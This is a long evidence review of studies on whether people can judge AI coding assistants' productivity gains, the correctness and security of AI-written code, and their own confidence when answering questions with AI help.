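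METR also looked closely at the seven people who had answered at least two of the value questions with a gain of ten times or more. It inspected published work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described things that agents probably couldn't do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information about the last two. These seven cases are weak evidence about the typical answer, but they are a reason not to accept claims of the largest gains without proof.

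The people who answered may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. People with strong opinions about AI are probably more likely to finish a long survey about it.

Programmers at a large bank gave much lower estimates. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 3,000 engineers at BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 3% of a 40-hour week. The survey's highest option was "2+ hours per week", so it couldn't record very large savings, and it may have led people to think small ones were normal. The version of Copilot most of these engineers had used was probably also less powerful than the agents many of METR's respondents used.

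Engineers' satisfaction with Copilot and the time they said it saved them had a correlation of only 0.34. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving at most half an hour a week, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied although they reported saving over two hours. Chen et al. also interviewed 11 colleagues, who described other benefits, such as needing less help from co-workers, and concerns, such as losing technical expertise. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether programmers are faster.

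In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, a 2026 survey that questioned developers twice, 82% said in the second round that they spent less time writing code. On average, they reported spending less time on five of six activities, with code review the exception. Screen recordings from METR's trial show a similar pattern, so programmers do seem to notice that AI moves work from writing to checking, though they have more trouble judging how AI changes their total time.

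Across the whole field, opinions are more favourable than measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and sorted 167 results about productivity by whether they came from people's perceptions or from objective data:

| | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
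| Objective | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

This is only indirect evidence that programmers overrate AI. The two rows mostly come from different studies, and the perceived results often concern different things from the objective ones, such as satisfaction rather than the number of pull requests. Some papers also contributed several results, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Wittig and colleagues add that some questionnaires can hardly produce a negative result, because someone who disagrees that AI improves her productivity may mean either that it makes no difference or that it makes her slower. Still, more than half of the objective results were positive, so the favourable opinions have some basis.

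### Whether AI helps, and whether programmers can tell

AI very probably makes most programmers who use it heavily faster today. It already made programmers faster on a simple exercise in 2022. The slowdown in early 2025 occurred with weaker tools and with experts working on huge projects they knew very well, and the later trial suggests a speedup even though it left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. The size of the gain is much less certain. A threefold increase in speed is believable for people who can give agents large, well-defined pieces of work, but the value of their work probably rises by less. Experts making small changes to code they know well may still gain little.

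Even if better tools make programmers faster, programmers may still be unable to tell how much time they save. A programmer who has believed since early 2025 that AI saves her 20% of her time may have been wrong at first and become right only because the tools improved. She can probably trust her sense of which tasks suit AI better than others. She can also trust her impression that AI saved her time when an agent finishes in an hour what used to take her a week, provided that the result is correct and she would have done the work anyway. But her impression is almost worthless for speedups or slowdowns of 20% or 30%, and she would have to time a long series of comparable tasks to detect them.

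## Can programmers judge AI-written code and their own grasp of it?

A coding agent saves a programmer time only if its code is right, so she has to judge whether it is. She also has to judge whether she understands the code well enough to change it later. For *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Looi (2026) surveyed 147 developers, about 74% of whom said that AI improved the quality of their code. Looi didn't examine any code, so we know only that most of them were satisfied with it.

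### Confidence in insecure code

Security is hard for programmers to judge because insecure code usually works. A login page with a security flaw still lets customers in, and nothing looks wrong until an attacker finds the flaw.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks with security risks. A random 33 of them had an AI assistant and the other 14 did not, though everyone could search the internet. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. These are the shares of answers that were secure, whether or not they fully worked:

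| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI did worse on four of the five tasks, but on all five they were more confident on average that their answers were secure. One participant took the AI's code for signing messages, added a missing library, wrote tests that passed, and submitted an insecure answer.

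The paper is famous, but its evidence is limited. The group without AI had only 14 people, so one person's result changes the group's percentage by seven points. After the researchers adjusted for experience and training, the overall difference in security between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). People who gave secure answers also trusted the AI less. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 1.5, against 4.0 for people with insecure answers, but only four people with AI had solved that task securely.

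Perry and colleagues' experiment is now out of date as a measurement of AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working solutions scored an average of 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from Perry and colleagues' results. The biggest improvement was in password storage, which 40% of developers without AI got wrong, compared with 19% of those with it.

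### The same programmers with and without AI

Researchers could test whether AI distorts programmers' judgement by asking programmers how confident they are of doing a task by hand and with AI, and then testing both. Very few studies come close to this. The closest is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers hired 44 freelance developers to each do two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. The researchers varied which task came first and which one allowed Copilot.

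The simpler task was to connect a program securely to a server. The harder one was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers beforehand that security would matter. After each task, the developers rated how much they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely".

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
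|---|---|---|
| Simpler task: code worked | 100% | 100% |
| Harder task: code worked | 45% | 91% |
| Either task: code was fully secure | 0% | 0% |
| Either task: developer believed it was secure | 70% | 70% |

Copilot made developers much more likely to produce working code on the harder task, but they overrated their code's security just as much without it. In each condition, 31 of the 44 developers agreed that they had solved the task securely. On the harder task without Copilot, 14 agreed although only 10 had fully working code, so at least four believed they had securely solved a task they hadn't finished. These results suggest that Copilot neither caused this overconfidence nor corrected it.

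Mousavi and colleagues applied a strict standard, though. Every solution to the simpler task failed because it didn't check that the server's name matched its certificate, and a developer who called her code secure could reasonably have meant that it was secure in most other ways. Because no solution was fully secure, the experiment can't test developers' resolution, meaning their ability to tell secure code from insecure code. The developers also gave their ratings only after each task, so we don't know what they would have predicted beforehand.

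Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later asked Copilot to review the code in 38 of the saved chats. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified security protocols and 42% of the missing name checks, but missed several faults in the harder task entirely. Developers who doubted their code could therefore have improved it with one more request, but most had no such doubts.

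In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected confidence ratings, which the Java experiment lacks, but did not test the code. In mid-2025 they asked scientists who program to describe one recent task they had done with AI. The 527 who answered also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their ability to do the task alone, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

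In a survey of scientists, self-confidence rose with programming experience, but confidence in the AI did not. The two were equal at about four years of experience. Scientists with less experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, and those with more tended to trust themselves more. This is roughly what we would see if their beliefs were accurate, since beginners have more to gain from AI. But they were describing tasks they had chosen to use AI for, so the survey mostly leaves out the tasks they didn't trust it with.

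More worryingly, the programmers' confidence in evaluating the code was almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in themselves (0.30). The link with self-confidence makes some sense, because someone who could write the code herself is better placed to judge it. But a reliable AI doesn't make anyone better at finding its mistakes. People who rarely find errors may conclude that they are good at checking, when they may be missing errors.

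Counting checks is a crude measure because one good check can be more useful than three poor ones. Just over half of the scientists mentioned running the code, 19% reading it, 3% automated tests and 2% asking another person to look at it. One admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

### Why reading code is a weak check

Suppose the programmer whose shop charges some customers twice asks an assistant for a function that detects this. It receives the times of one customer's charges, in seconds, and should return True if any two of them are less than a minute apart:

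```python
def charged_twice(times, gap=60):
    for a in times:
        for b in times:
            if a != b and abs(a - b) < gap:
                return True
    return False
```

She tries it with charges at 0, 300 and 900 seconds and gets False, then with charges at 0, 300 and 330 seconds and gets True. Both answers are right. But if the shop charges a customer twice at second 300, the function returns False and misses an obvious double charge.

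The fault is in `a != b`, which means "a is not equal to b". The assistant added this check so the function wouldn't compare a charge with itself, but the check also skips two separate charges made at the same time. The function should have compared the charges' positions in the list instead.

If the programmer had written the function herself, she would have had to work out how to avoid comparing a charge with itself. That would have meant deciding what makes two charges different, and she might have realised that two charges can have the same time. She could still have made the same mistake. But if she hadn't known how to write that line, she would have got stuck and discovered a gap in her understanding.

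Reading the finished function doesn't force her to make that decision. The line seems to mean "two different charges", which is what she wants, so she carries on. She feels she understands the code because she has an interpretation of every line, but one of them is wrong.

Passing tests are evidence only about the kinds of input she tried. If 1 customer in 200 has two charges at the same second and no other close pair, tests on 20 randomly chosen customers have about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of missing the fault. A single test with two equal times would reveal it, but she has to think of that test.

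Asking the AI to write the tests doesn't necessarily help, because it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. The function above is adapted from an AI-written assertion with the same mistake, given as an example by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result lacks some required property. Given two charges at second 300, an assertion of this kind would pass the faulty function's answer and raise an error on the correct one.

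Kaufman and colleagues also ran an online survey in which 86 Python programmers each read ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and said whether the assertion was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, so it didn't help them tell when they were about to accept an incorrect one.

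Checking assertions by reading them would achieve little if programmers judged them only as accurately as in the study. If nine in ten assertions were correct, programmers would reject about a quarter of the correct ones, and 7% of those they kept would still be wrong, compared with 10% before checking. Real assertions may be easier to judge, because the researchers left out trivial ones and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall, and poor ones raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

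### When finished work hides a lack of understanding

Programmers can judge AI-written code better if they have already worked out what it should look like, because they can compare it with their own plan. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, observed this difference among beginners. They watched 21 students in an introductory course write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. The students had 35 minutes and could use Copilot and ChatGPT. They talked through what they were doing while a device tracked their eyes, so the researchers could see when they looked at suggestions and instructions without mentioning them. The researchers then interviewed the students.

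All but one of the 21 students finished, taking 17 minutes on average. The stronger ones used AI to produce code they already intended to write, and ignored suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful. Others struggled to understand the problem or followed the AI in the wrong direction. Ten students had at least one such difficulty, and those with lower grades tended to have more of the difficulties that AI introduced. According to the researchers, students who struggled often thought they had done better than they had, and finished with an "illusion of competence".

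This description is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' interpretation of what students said and did. Prather and colleagues did not describe testing the students on a similar problem without AI, so they had no score to compare with the students' self-assessments. They also had no comparison group working without AI. An earlier study found many of the same difficulties in students who worked on the same problem before these tools existed, so AI didn't create all of them. But struggling students now usually end up with a working program, so they no longer get the clearest sign that they haven't understood.

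*(Im)Paired Programming*, which compared a coding agent with a chatbot, also measured understanding directly. Its 54 computer science students built a variation of noughts and crosses as a web page, then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at all of it.

Students with the agent produced more accurate programs but did much worse on the questions. Among them, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as those who knew a lot but understood it less well, so a teacher or employer could not have told the two groups apart by the accuracy of their programs.

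The students who used the agent seem to have known this. They reported weaker understanding than the others but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, and many knowingly accepted that trade-off. *(Im)Paired Programming* is therefore evidence that people don't always mistake working code for their own understanding.

It is also unclear how much the lost understanding mattered. Half of the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, which a working programmer can look up. The two groups did not clearly differ on the questions about what would happen if part of the code changed. Students who had used the agent then did slightly better at adding features without it, because they started from better programs. But among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

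Smaller studies also give mixed results. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program, with and without Copilot. They performed better with Copilot but understood the program about equally well either way. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) describes a classroom study by Rojas-Galeano in which 20 undergraduates wrote programs with AI and then extended them alone. Students who had rated their understanding highly did much worse on their own.

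*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests asking people to explain the program aloud, find a fault in it or change it some time later, as a better test of their understanding than whether the code works. Each task requires them to produce something instead of recognising it, which reveals gaps in what they understand.

### Code that nobody reads

The function above has only six lines, yet its fault is easy to miss. A coding agent may change 1,200 lines in 15 files at once. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take more than three hours, which could cancel out the time the agent saved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers also have to follow work that takes many steps, decide when to interrupt it and respond when the agent asks for permission. They often have to make these judgments without having seen most of the work.

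Some programmers approve every edit an AI agent makes. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who automatically accepted the agent's edits understood their code less well, as did those who pasted the instructions into the prompt. Accepting edits automatically may have reduced their understanding, or students who already understood little may have seen no point in reading the edits.

Other programmers choose not to read the code AI writes for them. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for telling an AI what you want and forgetting "that the code even exists". The programmer Simon Willison says it isn't vibe coding if a person has reviewed, tested and understood the code, even if AI wrote every line. *Vibe Coding* adopts this definition and describes an extreme case, in which the developer Peter Steinberger ran about a hundred agents on one project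 without stopping to read their code.

A vibe coder judges the program by running it, which works well when everything that matters is visible. The scientists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues were most confident about evaluating code that drew charts, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Looking at a chart shows whether the bars are blue, but it won't necessarily reveal that the program dropped a tenth of the data before drawing them. Similarly, a shop owner who watches her new duplicate detector catch three double charges can't see any it missed.

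Unread code also creates work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites records from software teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%, although such figures may include time waiting for a reviewer. The Rust programming language project has banned vibe-coded contributions, and the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label code they wrote with AI.

### Can tests and review replace understanding?

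Defenders of this way of working reply that programmers have always relied on code they haven't read. Hardly anyone who uses an encryption library understands how it works inside. Programmers trust it because other people have reviewed it, it passes thousands of tests, and millions of users would have noticed if it failed. On this view, a team can trust an agent's code for the same reasons. It can run automated tests, have someone else review the change, and then release it to a few users before everyone else, undoing it if something goes wrong.

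The argument is strong when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. Suppose the shop handles 50,000 orders a day and uses the new function for 1% of them at first. If the fault affects 1 in 200 of those orders, it will occur about 2.5 times a day, and customers who have paid twice will probably complain within a week. The programmer can then withdraw the function and refund a few customers without understanding the code.

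Tests can be just as good a substitute when something else provides the right answers. A team that translates an old program into a new language can run both versions on a million past orders and compare the results. This check requires little knowledge of how either version works, as long as the past orders include the unusual cases and the old program handled them correctly.

Staged release is much less effective against rare faults. At that early stage, a fault that affects 1 order in 100,000 would show up about once in 200 days, and the team would have released the function to everyone long before then. The shop can tolerate a fault this rare if it charges someone twice, but if it deletes the customer database, undoing the release won't restore the data.

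Security holes are even harder to catch this way. All 44 solutions to the simpler Java task worked but omitted the same check on the server's identity. Ordinary customers would never have triggered the fault, so a staged release would not have revealed it. Scientific programs that simulate something nobody can observe have a similar problem, because no user can report that the answer is wrong.

Review helps with these cases only if the reviewer understands the code, and increasingly the reviewer may be another AI. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, closed its reward scheme for reporting faults because people were flooding it with worthless AI-written reports. But he also says that skilled people using AI have found serious vulnerabilities that earlier tools missed. An AI reviewer can probably take over much of the line-by-line reading, but someone still has to tell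 it what the program should do and judge whether the tests cover that.

That takes a different kind of understanding from knowing how the code works. The shop's programmer could have caught the fault in `charged_twice` without reading any Python if she had known that the payment system sometimes sends the same charge twice in one second and had asked for a test of that case.

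## Does AI make people overconfident in their answers?

People who answer questions with an AI that is usually right should be more confident than people who answer alone. A rise in confidence is therefore a sign of overconfidence only if it is larger than the rise in accuracy. It also doesn't show whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones (resolution), a separate problem that people often confuse with overconfidence when discussing AI. Several of the best-known experiments are easy to misread because the researchers made the AI give wrong answers on purpose.

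### A law school test with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 13.7 for ChatGPT alone and 9.5 for 3,543 people who had worked on the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

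Afterwards, participants estimated that they had solved 16.5 problems, about 3.5 too many. The first experiment had no group of its own working without AI, so this overestimate can't be firmly attributed to AI. The second experiment, with 452 people, included such a group, and the researchers promised participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Solved | Estimated | Overestimate |
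|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. ChatGPT improved people's test scores but didn't make them better or worse at estimating those scores.

The result looks less harmless if we count errors instead. People without AI made 10.3 errors and thought they had made 6.4, or about 62% of the real number. People with ChatGPT made 6.7 and thought they had made 2.9, or 43%. Both groups misjudged their scores by about the same amount. But someone using her estimate to decide how long to look for mistakes will probably stop too early in both cases, and sooner with ChatGPT.

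Participants in the first experiment also estimated that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, about 4 too many. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, about 2 more than people in the earlier study did. Subtracting the second error from the first suggests they overrated ChatGPT's advantage by about two problems. This figure is rough because the second error compares two different groups of people.

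How well participants thought they had scored probably depended a lot on how good they thought ChatGPT was, since people who copy most of their answers from ChatGPT can estimate their own scores only by estimating ChatGPT's. About three quarters of the messages sent to ChatGPT were near copies of the problem, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning its answers.

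Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. Their ratings averaged 82 out of 100 on problems they got right and 77 on problems they got wrong. Confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.62 (guessing gives 0.5). Fernandes and colleagues did not compare this with the resolution of people working alone in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that AI caused the low resolution.

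*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind, using a test at the end of a trial. Resolution was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with ordinary AI help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups also underestimated their scores. These results describe how well people judged their answers at the end of the trial, and may not apply to answers they are still working on with an AI.

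### Does knowing more about AI make it worse?

In the study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants who said they had more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more.

The correlation was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated their scores. Two other parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear connection with overestimation. People also rated their own knowledge on the questionnaire, and someone who tends to rate herself highly will claim both to understand AI and to have scored well, even if neither belief causes the other.

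People who reported more technical understanding did no better on the test. Knowing how a language model works may not help anyone notice when its answer to a logic problem is wrong. It's reasonable to doubt that a course on the technology would improve people's judgement, but this experiment gives little reason to think one would do harm.

### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they did, while the best performers underestimate themselves. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of students but believed they had done better than 62%.

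Critics such as Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argue that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Suppose nobody who takes a 20-question test has any idea how it went, so everyone guesses 12. People who scored 6 then overestimate by 6, and people who scored 15 underestimate by 3, although they all have equally little insight. Luck produces the same pattern, because the lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day, and they will guess too high if they estimate their score from their usual ability. Repeating the experiment with more people doesn't answer this objection, because the artefact would appear again.

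At first sight, the pattern also appeared with ChatGPT. The 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 problems and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. But Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared, because they used a statistical model that tries to separate it from a general habit of guessing too high. In simplified form, a person with skill $\theta$ solves a share $\Phi(\theta)$ of the problems, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. She believes that she solved

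$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the general habit of guessing too high, and $\sigma$ measures how far people's estimates bunch together in the middle. If $\sigma$ is 1, everyone overrates their skill by the same amount. If it is larger than 1, weak performers overestimate more and strong ones may underestimate, which is the Dunning-Kruger effect. The researchers estimated $b$ at 0.23 and $\sigma$ at 1.78 for the earlier study without AI, and 0.45 and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

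| Problems solved | Believes, without AI | Believes, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

The effect disappeared because strong performers also began to overestimate themselves. Weak performers did not become more accurate, so AI did not correct a bias.

The disappearance is uncertain because ChatGPT pushed most people towards the same score, and 136 of the 246 participants solved 14, 15 or 16 problems. A one-problem difference between people using the same AI on the same test is largely luck, so their estimates have little real difference in skill to reflect.

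In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had 249 people solve logical reasoning problems with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little, which made the person and AI perform worse together. This fits the idea that people compare themselves with the AI before deciding whether to follow it. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study also overrated themselves, but they overrated ChatGPT even more.

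### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how an AI's answer affects people's willingness to do this, in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

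The researchers chose these details because people seldom write about them online, so a language model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. Participants in the first experiment could question the model directly, while those in the later experiments saw answers saved from the first.

With no AI available, participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% when they could ask the AI. In the second experiment (Study 1b), the figures were 44% and 3%. The remaining three experiments also varied whether people earned money for being right:

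| | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was just as large. So even advice people didn't ask for can stop them from admitting ignorance. This matters for search engines that put an AI summary above the results.

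Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, since they got 28% right, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points.

Many participants seem to have copied the AI's answers. By my count, two of the 18 saved answers contained something the researchers would have accepted (green for a turtle and white for a football kit). Someone who copied every answer would have got about 11% right, which is close to what people with AI scored when they weren't paid for accuracy.

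### What payment changed

People in the payment groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Answering therefore made money on average only when a person was more than 50% likely to be right.

Payment made people ask the AI for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Paid participants also got more answers right in all three experiments, but they still rarely declined to answer. In Study 2, those with AI got 17% right and about 81% wrong, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost 1.2 cents per question, so both groups would have done better by not answering at all.

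The people with AI chose sensibly given their average confidence of 73.5, but that confidence was misplaced. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no clear sign of this. In Study 3, payment slightly increased that willingness whether or not people had AI, and the large effect of AI remained.

### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

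Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the tool was unreliable. I don't think this follows, because participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who has found AI good at trivia has reason to expect a right answer about a film, and it makes sense for her to say "I don't know" less often once she has a source to ask.

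The experiments show that people will accept confident wrong answers to questions that many of them would otherwise have said they couldn't answer. Some participants must also have given up correct answers, because the groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Even this doesn't prove bad judgement, since it can also be reasonable to replace a weak guess with an answer from a usually reliable source.

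The fall in accuracy from 28% to 10% doesn't show AI's normal effect, because the researchers built it into the experiment. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the other questions correctly. With one of those models, participants would probably have been more accurate than people working alone, and some of their extra confidence would have been justified.

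### How much of the extra confidence is justified?

To test whether AI makes people overconfident, researchers need an AI that is sometimes right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind quickly is often wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

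In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Using hidden instructions, the researchers had it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the AI solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. People working alone solved 45.8%.

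Confidence rose from 65.3% without AI to 77.0% with it. Since the AI was right about half the time, its users solved about 51% of the puzzles overall:

| | Solved | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 46% | 65% | 20 points |
| With AI | 51% | 77% | 26 points |

Nearly half of the extra confidence matched a real improvement. The rest made people about six points more overconfident than they would have been without AI.

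With a better AI, they might have been less overconfident than people without one. If $x$ is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, the results imply that its users solve

$$31.5\% + 39.5\% \times x$$

If people in the experiment followed the AI just as often and felt just as confident whatever its accuracy, an AI that was right 66% of the time would leave them as overconfident as people working alone. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would solve 69% of the problems and be overconfident by only eight points. The assumption is strong, but people's confidence in the experiment did not clearly fall when they happened to get more wrong advice.

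This calculation doesn't show whether users could tell right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is more useful here because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their average confidence was 77.5% without AI and 82.2% with AI available. Accuracy rose by a similar amount, from about 53% to 56%, so AI hardly changed their overconfidence.

Participants' confidence, however, did not differ by whether the AI was set to be right or wrong, although they solved 74% of the puzzles when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, as an extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, enough to raise a 50% chance to 55%.

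A more accurate AI would reduce errors, and could easily bring people's average confidence close to their accuracy, without making them better at finding the errors that remain. Someone who gets 95 answers in 100 right and is 95% sure of each one is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her tell which five are wrong.

Half of the participants in this experiment earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed more of its right answers, so they hadn't just become distrustful of the AI in general. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

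Shaw and Nave call the general pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their evidence doesn't establish that lack of scrutiny. They measured whether people followed the AI, so someone who read its explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as someone who didn't think at all. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These results could mean that people didn't scrutinize the answers, or that they did but missed the errors.

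### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested in four experiments whether people become more careful after an AI has misled them several times. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, that was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to give false information.

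For some participants the adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. (In some of the experiments, a third group had an adviser that was right half the time.) In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then changed to its answer:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
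|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they learned to distrust a bad adviser, though not completely. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

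In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question that each participant was very unsure about. In the third, they chose one that the participant had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, so persuasion was less common. Even so, nearly half of the participants without feedback gave up their correct answer on the advice of an adviser that had been wrong every time.

In the first experiment, confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The experiment's design helps explain why accuracy didn't improve. The adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time, so people who always followed it would have stayed at about 50%. Confidence would probably have risen somewhat if people had just thought about the question again, because the researchers had picked answers with unusually low confidence.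 But a rise of 55 points is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

Participants without feedback had some awareness of the problem. In the second experiment, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the bad adviser 4.0 and the good one 3.0, yet they followed both equally often. This is another case where monitoring didn't lead to control, although participants gave these ratings at the end and may not have had the same doubts during the conversations.

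Jones and colleagues told their models to persuade people, an instruction assistants don't normally have. An assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake may also withdraw it when the user objects. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people detect bad advice than of how often they receive it. They also suggest why experience with AI may not correct overconfidence, since people often ask about things they can't check and find out much later, if ever, whether the answer was right.

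### What models know and what users think they know

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Users never see these probabilities, which can sometimes warn that an answer may be wrong, but researchers can use them to measure the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared this confidence with how likely people thought the model's answers were to be right after reading its explanations.

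The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. When people saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their confidence was a less reliable guide than the models' to which answers were wrong.

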